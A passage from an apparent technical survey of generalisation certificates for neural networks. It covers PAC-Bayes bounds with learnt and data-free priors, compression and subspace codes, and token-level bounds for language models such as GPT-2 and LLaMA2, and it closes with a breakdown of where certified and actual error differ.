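The square-root objective gave the tightest certificate in all six rows, although its bound is the loosest of the three at low risk. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the square-root bound being tighter when the risk is above 25%. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the objectives use the bounded cross-entropy, which stayed below 0.1 in every run. A more likely reason is that the square root is very steep near zero, which keeps the posterior close to a good prior. For the 15-layer network with a 50% prior, the divergence was about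 18 nats with the square-root objective and 130 with the quadratic one. The extra movement lowered the empirical risk by only 0.3 points, too little to offset the larger divergence.

The lambda objective gave the lowest test errors and the loosest certificates. The lambda bound equals the quadratic bound when λ has its best value, so the difference must come from how training adjusted λ. In the lambda objective, one nat of divergence raises the objective by the same amount as 1/λ units of total loss. For the same 15-layer network, the best λ at the end of quadratic training would have been about 0.35. If λ stayed near its starting value of 1, the penalty on divergence was nearly three times too small, and the posterior moved too far from the prior.

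### Choosing hyperparameters by the certificate

People usually choose training settings, such as the learning rate, by measuring the error on a validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead chose the settings that gave the lowest certificate. They trained more than 600 convolutional networks with different settings on a tenth of the MNIST training set, and networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. The relationship was close for accurate networks and noisier for less accurate ones. It also held, less strongly, for the ordinary network at the centre of the posterior, which the certificate doesn't cover. When they kept the settings fixed and varied the depth and width of fully connected networks, they found a roughly linear relationship between certificate and test error.

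A certificate selected in this way must be corrected for the number of priors tried, because each setting for the prior produces a different prior. Trying different learning rates for the posterior needs no correction. For a learnt prior, the grid contained 7 standard deviations, 3 learning rates, 2 values of momentum (a setting that smooths the gradient steps) and 5 dropout rates, or 210 priors in all. A union bound that splits the failure probability equally among them adds ln 210, about 5.3 nats. Averaged over 30,000 images, this raises the convolutional network's certificate from 1.55% to about 1.64%.

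The published certificates leave this correction out. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue in a footnote that even 42 million combinations would make no significant difference, since they would add only 17.6 nats. That is right for most of their networks, but the extra nats would raise the 1.55% certificate to about 1.8%, because kl inversion magnifies small additions when the divergence is close to zero. The Monte Carlo margin is also valid only if the network was chosen before the 150,000 draws. The easiest remedy is to make new draws for the selected network.

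### Learning and certifying with the same data

In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) call a method *self-certified* if it uses all the available data to produce both a predictor and a reasonably tight certificate for it. They propose calling a certificate tight if it has the same order of magnitude as the best test error reported for the dataset. Projects with little data would benefit most from such a method, since they would not have to set aside examples for validation and testing. The researchers tested the idea on four small datasets, removing up to 98% of the examples. Using all the remaining data for training and certification gave tighter certificates than first setting aside 10% as a test set, and the benefit was largest when data were scarce.

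Learning the prior from part of the training data can lower the certificate, but too large a share leaves too few examples to compute it. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, varied the share from 0% to 90% on six datasets, using networks with 100 units per hidden layer. The first examples used for the prior helped most. On MNIST, the certificate was 32.1% with a data-free prior, 8.2% when the prior used 10% of the training data, 4.7% with 25% and 3.0% with 50%. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, the certificate was 12.7% with half the data and 18.2% with 90%, even though the test error was slightly lower with 90%, because only about 370 emails were left to compute the certificate.

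*Bound to Disagree* (2026) confirms that a fairly small share of the data can be enough to fit the prior. It used the same training code and fitted the prior for a convolutional network on 20% of MNIST. The certificate was 2.3%, with a test error of 0.8% and a divergence of under 5 nats.

A small divergence also means that the network learnt little from the rest of the data. In the MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the convolutional posterior moved only about 3 nats from its learnt prior, and both had a test error of 1.0%. The second half of the images were used in training, but in effect they served only to measure the error of a network trained on the first half.

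The posterior did learn from the second half of the data on CIFAR-10, where the lambda objective lowered the nine-layer network's error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1%. But the divergence rose to about 1,500 nats and the certificate to 37.3%. The square-root objective gave a tighter certificate, 29.0%, but did not improve on the prior. In these experiments, then, the certificate was tight only when the posterior learned little from the certification data. An ordinary nine-layer network trained on 95% of the images had 19.5% error.

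Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do not claim to have achieved self-certified learning. They say this would take either tests on a wide range of datasets and architectures or a theory of when the certificates are tight.

### Training on the error count itself

All these networks were certified for the error count but optimised for a different loss. The error count has no useful gradient for a single sampled network, but its average over the posterior changes smoothly with the posterior's means and standard deviations. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2021) gives a way to compute the gradient of that average.

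The method uses the last layer, where each output is a weighted sum of the signals from the last hidden layer, plus a constant. The weights and the constant are independent Gaussians, so once the algorithm has sampled the hidden layers and the signals are fixed, each output is also Gaussian. Its mean is the sum of each signal times its weight's mean, plus the constant's mean. Its variance is the sum of each squared signal times its weight's variance, plus the constant's variance.

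With two classes, the probability of an error is the probability that the wrong class's Gaussian output exceeds the right one's, which has a simple formula. For example, if the mean output for the right class is 2 higher and both variances are 1, the probability is 7.9%. This probability changes smoothly with the means and variances, whereas a sampled network is either right or wrong on the image. With ten classes there is no such formula, so the algorithm draws random outputs for the nine wrong classes, takes the largest, and calculates the probability that the right class's output falls below it. On average over the draws, this probability and its slope equal their true values.

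For the convolutional MNIST network with a data-free prior, Clerico and colleagues lowered the certificate from the 21.7% of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues to 13.5%. Removing the mismatch between the two losses therefore helped much more than switching between the three bounds had. On CIFAR-10, with half the data used for the prior, the certificate fell from 29.0% to 20.7% for the nine-layer network, but only from 19.5% to 18.6% for the 15-layer one. With 70% of the data used for the prior, the 15-layer certificate fell from 16.7% to 16.0%. The 20.7% certificate for the nine-layer network is below the 25.2% test error of the earlier study's prior, so Clerico and colleagues must either have started from a better prior or have learnt much more from the second half of the data.

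García-Pérez and colleagues tackled the same mismatch by changing the weight of each term in the gradient. Their 2025 preprint, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, starts from the exact certificate instead of an explicit formula. The certificate q is the solution of kl(p‖q) = K, where p is the empirical risk and K is the complexity term. Differentiating both sides of this equation gives the slope of q exactly. From the slopes we can work out how many training errors a nat of divergence is worth:

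1 / ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

For p = 0.02 and K = 0.01, q is 0.0465, and moving the posterior one nat closer to the prior lowers q only if it adds fewer than 1.15 training errors. The limit is 1.6 errors for the quadratic bound and 3.5 for the square-root bound, so minimizing either one keeps the posterior too close to the prior.

This calculation assumes that the loss counts errors. With the bounded cross-entropy, an error has much less influence than it should. In the 2021 experiment with a data-free prior and the quadratic objective, the fully connected network had an empirical risk of 9.5% but a bounded cross-entropy of only 0.028. García-Pérez and colleagues plotted both during training and found that they were roughly proportional, so they estimate the ratio of risk to cross-entropy from running averages and multiply the gradient of the cross-entropy by it.

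They tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with a data-free prior. The correction lowered the certificate from 42.5% to 34.5% for the quadratic objective and from 35.6% to 32.5% for the exact gradient. When they also tuned the weight of the KL term by hand, the quadratic bound, the exact gradient and one of their new explicit bounds all gave 31.5%. This suggests that the choice of training bound matters mainly because it sets the balance between errors and KL divergence, which a single tuned coefficient can also do.

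The result is also no better than the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained on a similar network by searching over hyperparameters. Clerico and colleagues got their much larger gain on MNIST with a convolutional network, so the two methods are not directly comparable. But a plausible reason for a difference is that the rescaling changes the total weight of the cross-entropy gradient but not how that weight is spread over the images, whereas the slope of the true error is largest for images near the decision threshold.

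### Certifying CIFAR-10 networks with a data-free prior

García-Pérez and colleagues avoided learnt priors because they consider them equivalent to a train/test split on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10. With data-free priors and the corrected exact gradient, they certified three small convolutional networks:

| Layers | Weights | Limit on empirical risk | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 58.7% | 73.8% |
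| 4 | 315,722 | 57.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 12,266 | 60.1% | 75.6% |

The certificates are below the 90% error of guessing, but the networks misclassify more than half of their training images. Two of the three have fewer weights than there are training images, so they aren't overparametrised like the networks of 2017. The training objective mattered more here than on MNIST. For the five-layer network, the quadratic objective left the posterior equal to the prior and gave a vacuous certificate. Larger networks gave vacuous certificates with every objective.

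The preprint's abstract describes these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is wrong because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained 16.7% with a learnt prior. The version published in 2026 narrows the claim to the first bounds on the error rate with a data-free prior. This is still too broad, because Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, had compressed the network to certify an error of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, and had also claimed to be first. Their certificate is more than 15 points lower than the best from García-Pérez and colleagues, and is also lower than the limit on the empirical risk for two of the three networks García-Pérez and colleagues tested.

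The new result may still be the first useful one for Gaussian posteriors trained on the bound. When Lotfi and colleagues ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, they got an error bound of 89.9%, almost the same as the 90% error of random guessing.

Differential privacy can be used to certify larger networks without splitting the data or compressing the network. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) returns to the private priors of 2018, but fits them with DP-SGD, a standard private version of SGD, instead of Langevin dynamics. Its CIFAR-10 certificates were non-vacuous for convolutional networks with about 10,000, 5.9 million and 13.2 million weights, while data-free priors gave vacuous bounds for the larger networks.

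## Can a certificate come from compressing the network?

With Gaussian posteriors and a data-free prior, García-Pérez and colleagues could certify CIFAR-10 networks only up to about 300,000 weights. A different prior can certify networks with billions of weights. We compress the trained network into as few bits as possible and use a prior that gives lower probability to networks with longer descriptions. The KL divergence then becomes a count of the bits in the description, so a network with a short description gets a small bound.

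### From a bit count to a certificate

We start with a code, a fixed rule that decodes strings of bits into networks. The architecture, the random seed and the decompression program belong to the rule and cost nothing, as long as nobody chose them using the training examples. Let |h| be the length of the string for network h. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use the prior

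P(h) = m(|h|) · 2^(−|h|) / Z,

where m is any probability distribution over lengths and Z makes the total 1. Only 2^l strings have length l, so the terms for that length add up to at most m(l), and Z is at most 1. The posterior puts all its probability on one network, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is at most

|h| ln 2 + ln(1/m(|h|)).

Nearly all of this comes from the code itself, which contributes 0.69 nats per bit. If m(l) is proportional to 1/l², the length adds 2 ln|h| plus half a nat, or 19 nats for a code of 10,000 bits.

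A single network with fixed weights needs no average over a posterior, so the weighted union bound completes the derivation. For a fixed network with true risk R, the probability that its empirical risk r falls below R with kl(r‖R) greater than ε is at most e^(−nε). Setting this limit equal to h's share δP(h) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network whose true risk exceeds its empirical risk satisfies

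kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ [|h| ln 2 + ln(1/m(|h|)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

Kl inversion turns this into a certificate.

As a hypothetical example, a ten-class network has 100,000 weights and 50,000 training examples, and δ = 0.05. At 32 bits per weight, the code has 3.2 million bits, or 64 per training example, and the certificate is vacuous. If compression shortens the code to 10,000 bits and the compressed network misclassifies 5% of the training examples, the numerator is 6,931 + 19 + 3 = 6,953 nats, the right-hand side is 0.139, and the certificate is 24.5%. With half as many bits and the same training error, the certificate would be 17.3%. But if the extra compression doubled the training error to 10%, the certificate would be 24.7%, slightly worse than with the 10,000-bit code.

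### Pruning and rounding an ImageNet network

Zhou and colleagues used compression methods developed to fit networks onto small devices. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Quantisation replaces each remaining weight with the nearest value from a short list, so the compressed network can be stored as the list, the positions of the non-zero weights and a few bits for each of those weights.

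They then shortened the description further by adding noise to the weights. A compressed network usually tolerates small random changes to its weights, so the code specifies them more precisely than necessary. They used a Gaussian posterior around the non-zero weights and a prior that mixes Gaussians around every network the code can express. The posterior overlaps with many components of this mixture, which lowers the KL divergence. Hinton and van Camp's "bits back" argument gives the same kind of saving.

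On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues started from LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights. They kept 1.5% of the weights and rounded them to 16 values per layer. The code took 8.1 KiB, adding noise to the weights saved 1.9 KiB, and the resulting certificate guaranteed an error rate of at most 46%. That certificate is much looser than the ones Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained by minimising the bound, but it required no training on a PAC-Bayes objective.

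The main result was on ImageNet. SqueezeNet, a small network that its designers had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, had a certified error bound of 98.6% without further compression. To get a better bound, Zhou and colleagues took MobileNet, another network built for phones, pruned two thirds of its weights and rounded the rest. This reduced the code from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB, or an effective 350 KiB after the noise adjustment.

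The certificate for this network was 96.5%, against 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The pruned network's error on validation images was about 40%. For top-five error, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most likely, the certificate was 89%, against 99.5% for guessing. These were the first non-vacuous certificates for ImageNet, but they are very loose, because 350 KiB is still more than two bits per training image. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a certificate of about 32% if it could fit into 30 KiB.

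### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts from a network that nobody trained to be short. Lotfi and colleagues obtained their 58.2% certificate for CIFAR-10 by building compression into the training. They write the D weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialization, w is a vector of only d numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only w. A random seed generates θ₀ and P, so the code has to contain only w. The number d can follow the difficulty of the task, from 1,000 for MNIST to 10,000 for CIFAR-100, whatever the size of the network. Multiplying by a full random matrix would be slow for large networks, so they build P from two much smaller random matrices.

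Lotfi and colleagues also learn the quantisation. Each entry of w takes one of a few values, usually seven, and training adjusts these values together with w. Arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones, then encodes w. For MNIST, 1,000 entries with seven possible values take at most about 2,800 bits, and the list of values and their frequencies takes about 180 more. The total is about 0.4 KB, compared with 6.2 KiB for Zhou and colleagues. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random subspace with pruning and kept the rest of the method, the MNIST certificate rose from 11.6% to 47.9%, and the CIFAR-10 certificate became vacuous.

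Their prior is the *universal prior*, which gives a network h a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)). K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs h and marks its own end. Nobody can compute K(h), but the length of any actual code for h, plus a few extra bits to mark its end, is an upper limit on it. A certificate computed from that code is therefore valid, though it may be looser than the best possible one.

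The table gives the certificates at 95% confidence. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. In the pretraining column, θ₀ is a network trained on a different dataset, named in brackets. In the last column, θ₀ is a network trained on 50% or 80% of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Code, data-free prior | Data-free | Pretrained elsewhere | Learnt prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
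| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 9.0% (SVHN) | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 28.2% (CIFAR-10) | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 29.1% (ImageNet) | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 35.1% (ImageNet) | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 81.3% (ImageNet) | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 46 KB | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

From the code length and the certificate, we can calculate that the compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a third of its training images, and the ImageNet network about three quarters. The lowest data-free certificate therefore belongs to a network that few people would want to use, because a more accurate one would have needed enough extra bits to raise the certificate.

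Pretraining on another dataset uses none of the examples on which the bound is evaluated, so all of them still count toward the bound's sample size. It lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate by 23 points, even though the pretrained network was much larger. The change from the pretrained weights was easy to compress, regardless of the network's size.

The learnt priors gave the lowest certificates, but compression did not contribute to them. The best subspace dimension was zero for every dataset, which leaves the prior network unchanged. The certificate then bounds the error of an ordinary network using held-out examples, as a test-set bound does.

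### Why a network that memorises cannot be short

If a short code guarantees a small gap between true and empirical risk, a network with a large gap must have a long code. Lotfi and colleagues prove this for random labels by counting. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down. Fewer than one in 2^(c−1) of the possible sets of labels can be written with at least c fewer bits, because there are too few short strings. A network that reproduces all the labels encodes them, so for almost every random labelling its code needs close to 166,000 bits. At zero training error, a code of that length gives a certificate of 90%, equal to the error of random guessing.

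In their experiments, the error certificate for random labels on CIFAR-10 was 100% at every subspace dimension, because the network either had too few dimensions to fit the labels or took more bits to encode than the labels did. With the true labels, the best network and the corrections to its predictions together took 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for the raw labels.

Zhou and colleagues prove a version that also covers partial overfitting. Suppose we draw two examples for each place in the training set and toss a coin to decide which one to include. An overfitted network makes more mistakes on the examples it has not seen, so its mistakes carry information about the coin tosses. The network must contain at least that much information about its training set, so no code for it can be shorter than that on average. By their formula, a network with no training errors needs at least 0.76 bits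 per training example if its true risk is 90%, but only 0.03 bits if its true risk is 5%.

To test this, they also trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, then pruned them. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, and all could lose half their weights with almost no loss of accuracy, even when every label was random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on more random labels. The ability to remove half the weights is therefore not evidence that a network will generalize.

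### Language models, with documents as examples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing uniformly among V tokens gives a loss of log₂ V bits, which is 15.62 for the vocabulary of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, so a bound above that value is vacuous.

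As with image classifiers, cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by *prediction smoothing*. They replace the model's probability p for each token with

(1 − α)p + α/V,

so that no token ever has a probability below α/V. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss then varies over a range Δ of 18.8 bits, while smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to it. The bound for one compressed model h and m independent examples is

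R(h) ≤ r(h) + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This is the square-root form of the bound, multiplied by the range. The code for the model includes α, so α could be chosen after training.

Successive tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example. This made the number of examples, m, so small that the model's compressed description had to be extremely short. Their method, SubLoRA, trains GPT-2 from scratch. It writes the change in each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and restricts the entries of those matrices to a random subspace.

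For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, combining LoRA with the subspace gave a certificate of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 13.09 for LoRA alone and 14.59 for the subspace alone. The upper bound on how often the model's most likely next token is wrong was 96.4%.

The certified model predicted text much worse than an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size, with a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token against 4.35. A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing among nearly 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model. The certified model's output was often ungrammatical.

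Lotfi and colleagues also report that the certificates improve with model size, which would contradict the idea that larger models merely memorise more, but the evidence is thin. Four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had certificates between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, so the improvement was at most 0.17 bits and did not grow steadily with size. The largest model's certified next-token error was no better than the smallest model's. However, the researchers tuned the larger models much less thoroughly, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

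### Counting tokens instead of documents

The text corpus in these experiments, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens and far fewer documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as a data point. For a fixed model, it compares the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. The difference averages zero, whatever the preceding text. A running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next change is always zero. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can drift, and it gives the same formula as for independent examples, with the number of tokens as m.

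In exchange, the bound limits the average loss on fresh next tokens only for contexts that appear in the training text, not for new ones. When the context almost determines the next token, as in "the capital of France is", a fresh draw almost always gives the same token, so a model that memorised the sentence does as well as one that learnt the fact.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using a larger model to generate the fresh tokens, and found that it had a correlation of about 98% with the models' accuracy on other tasks. The comparison covers few models, and larger ones do better on both measures, so a high correlation is not surprising.

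With billions of examples, the code for a model can be much longer, so extreme compression is no longer necessary. Lotfi and colleagues certified models that others had trained normally, after rounding their weights to a few bits each. The table includes LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, with weights rounded to two bits. They evaluated its loss on a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, where random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits.

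| Model | Weights | Examples | Certificate (bits per token) | Certified next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SubLoRA | 124 million | documents | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, SubLoRA | 849 million | documents | 12.01 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, rounded | 124 million | tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, rounded | 355 million | tokens | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, rounded | 774 million | tokens | 10.47 | 89.5% |
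| LLaMA2, rounded | 7 billion | tokens | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, rounded | 13 billion | tokens | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, rounded | 70 billion | tokens | 6.39 | 58.3% |

The rounded 124-million-weight GPT-2 still writes good text, unlike the SubLoRA model. To check that the certificate reflects more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues also certified Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of counts for the last few tokens. The best chain used one preceding token and had a certificate of 10.5 bits. Chains that used more tokens did worse because their tables grew too large.

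Within each family of rounded models, the certificate gets worse as the model grows, because the penalty for size increases by more than the training loss falls. At two bits per weight, the largest LLaMA2 takes 140 billion bits, or roughly 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens. The square-root term in the bound is then about 0.2, and multiplying it by a loss range of about 20 bits gives a penalty of roughly 4 bits. For the smallest LLaMA2, the penalty is only about 1.3 bits.

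### Can the bound improve with scale?

In practice, developers train larger models on more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies the split of a fixed computing budget between weights and training tokens that gives the lowest loss. This split has about 20 tokens per weight at every scale. If each weight takes b bits, the complexity per token is therefore C = b ln 2 / 20, regardless of model size.

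They also replaced Azuma's inequality, which allows for the worst possible variation in the loss, with one that uses the variation actually observed. Their bound, in nats per token, is

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Here Σ measures how far the loss deviates from its expected value under the model's predictions, √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in loss from rounding the weights. The improvement comes from the largest term, where the range now multiplies C instead of √(C/2).

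Finzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with round numbers, with three bits per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000, and Σ and the quantisation gap both about 0.1. C is then about 1/9, and the four extra terms add up to 1.2 + 0.03 + 0.5 + 0.1, or about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the certificate is less than twice that, compared with 11 nats for random guessing. With the earlier inequality, the range term alone would have been at least 2.6 nats.

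Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, using versions with four bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it no longer worked after rounding. The certificate improved steadily with model size, partly because larger models had lower training loss. The gap between the certificate and the training loss also shrank, because Σ and the quantisation gap fell. Most of that gap comes from the two terms that depend only on C, which stayed the same.

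The gap can shrink much further only if the number of bits per weight falls as models grow. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does, by measuring how much a model learns during training. A model can compress its own training text by encoding each new token with its current predictions before learning from it. The length of this *prequential code*, minus the length of the same text encoded with the final model's predictions, estimates the information in the final model. For Pythia, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It was larger than the size of the rounded weights for the models they tested, but they expect it to fall below that size at 20 to 30 billion weights. Because the subtraction doesn't produce an actual code for the model, bounds that rely on it are not certificates.

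### Shorter codes in 2026

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this estimate with a code that can reconstruct the model. The model to be certified, called the student, generates candidate batches of training text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

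The code records only which candidate the teacher chose at each step. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the list of choices can repeat the training exactly, without the teacher or the data. Encoding each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, which is small when they nearly agree. The prequential code, by contrast, needs bits to encode every unpredictable word of the actual text.

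For models trained with the best split of weights and tokens, the code takes about one bit per weight. With 20 tokens per weight, this lowers the largest term in the bound of Finzi and colleagues from 1.5 nats at four bits to about 0.4. For models with billions of weights, the guarantees are tighter than four-bit rounding would give even if it caused no loss, and they improve with scale. The student also stays close to the teacher in quality.

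Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without producing it. Actually choosing a batch could require a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so they draw the batches directly from the teacher and report an upper bound on the expected code length. They show that the actual length stays very close to its expected value.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the average excess of the prequential code length over the final training loss limits the description length of the trained weights, then converts that limit into a guarantee on test error.

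Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task, so the code only has to describe the change and needs far fewer bits. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify models with billions of weights that learnt from automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first train a strong teacher without any size limit, then train a student to imitate it by adjusting a handful of numbers, sometimes only one. The complexity term in the bound counts only the bits needed to describe the student.

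Generated answers are random, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in generation as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Their certificate is a lower limit on accuracy. For example, with 10,000 prompts, many answers per prompt and a change of 100 bits, it would be about 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

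In the four domains, the certified accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9% to 51%. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. These certificates cover only what fine-tuning added, and they hold only if the original model was not trained on the prompts used to evaluate the bound.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the same kind of prior to models that grade other models' answers. It also marks the length of the code more compactly. This saves about three bits for a 1,000-bit code, which matters only when the description is very short.

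### The certificate belongs to the compressed model

A compression certificate covers only the compressed network. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, object that such bounds, including those of Zhou and colleagues, therefore don't explain why the original large network avoids overfitting.

How much this matters depends on the compression method. People run language models with rounded weights, so a certificate for one is directly useful. Pruning with added noise changes the network somewhat more, and the noise alone lowered MobileNet's training accuracy from 67% to 65%. Subspace training from scratch has no original network to compress. The SubLoRA model came from its own training run rather than from an ordinary GPT-2, and the better network of the same size that people would prefer to use still has a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits per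 token. *Bound to Disagree* extends a certificate to the original network by measuring how often the two networks disagree on fresh unlabelled data, which works well only if they rarely disagree.

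## How large is the gap between certified and actual error, and where does it come from?

The gap ranges from more than ten percentage points to less than one, and most of the difference comes from the prior. The 600-unit network of 2017 had a certified error of 16.1%, although the ordinary network it was built from misclassified only 1.8% of the test images. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a learnt prior to certify an error of about 1.6% for a convolutional MNIST network with a test error of 1.0%. We can break down both gaps by repeating the calculation with one component added at a time.

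### Two certificates, step by step

From the third row down, each row of the table adds one component to the row above. The test errors come from the original papers, and the lower rows are calculated from the published training errors and KL divergences.

| Stage | 600 units, data-free prior (2017) | Convolutional, learnt prior (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, test images | 1.8% | 1.04% |
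| Stochastic network, test images | 3.4% | 1.04% |
| Stochastic network, images used for the certificate | 2.7% | 1.18% |
| Plus the Monte Carlo margin | 2.8% | 1.27% |
| Plus the terms for confidence, sample size and prior variance | 3.3% | 1.57% |
| Plus the KL divergence (the certificate) | 16.1% | 1.62% |

In the right-hand column, the ordinary network is the one at the centre of the prior, trained on half of the images. Its published certificate is 1.55%, but the formula gives this value only if the logarithmic term uses all 60,000 images. If the term uses only the 30,000 images that played no part in the prior, the certificate is 1.62%.

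Weight noise nearly doubled the error of the 2017 network but did not measurably increase the error of the convolutional one. The convolutional network's prior was already centred on good weights, so it could be narrow, which allowed the noise to be small.

The small terms make up a larger share of the gap for the convolutional network than for the 2017 result. In 2017 they came to 27 nats. On their own they would raise 2.8% to 3.3%, but on top of a divergence of 5,144 nats they add only 0.05 points, because the bound from kl inversion rises fastest when the total is near zero. For the convolutional network they total only 9.5 nats, but they are the largest item in the gap because the divergence is about 3 nats. A union bound over the hyperparameters, which the published figure leaves out, would add about another 0.1 points.

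The KL divergence accounts for 12.8 of the 14.3 points between 1.8% and 16.1%, and it is far larger than the observed overfitting required. The stochastic network's error rose from 2.8% on the training images to 3.4% on the test images, so a total of 55,000 × kl(0.028‖0.034), or about 32 nats, would have given a certificate equal to the test error. The actual total was 5,171 nats. The certificate is looser because the theorem has to hold for every posterior at that KL divergence from the prior, including those that overfit badly.

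A better formula for the final bound would barely have helped. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, by Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, studies the general PAC-Bayes proof, in which any other convex function can replace the binary kl. It proves that, for a given empirical risk and KL divergence, no such function gives a smaller bound than kl inversion without its sample-size term. Dropping that term would lower the 2017 network's bound by only 0.02 points. The square-root form did shape the posterior during training, but by the final step the looseness was already in the KL divergence.

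The table also leaves out the accuracy lost by fitting the prior on half of the data instead of training on nearly all of it. On MNIST the loss is about 0.1 percentage points, measured against an ordinary convolutional network that was trained on 96% of the images and had a test error of 0.92%. On CIFAR-10 it is much larger. The nine-layer prior network was 5.7 points worse than ordinary training on 95% of the images when it was fitted on half of them, and 2.2 points worse when it was fitted on 70%. A certificate can therefore be close to the error of its own network even when that network is several points worse than one trained on nearly all the data.

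### Testing the prior network instead

The obvious alternative to the 2021 certificate is to skip the posterior. We take the ordinary network at the centre of the prior and count its errors on the 30,000 images it has never seen. The *Chernoff test-set bound* is then the largest q with

kl(observed error‖q) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

which is kl inversion with nothing but the confidence term. For an observed error of 1.04% and the same overall confidence of 96.5%, it gives 1.2%, against 1.6% for the PAC-Bayes certificate.

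Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, made this comparison for fourteen published certificates with learnt priors. The test-set bound was lower in thirteen. The table shows six of the fourteen, including the exception, a dataset on electricity prices.

| Data | Certificate examples | Test error of prior network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound |
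|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 7.7% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bioresponse (molecules) | 1,500 | 26.1% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.1% | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
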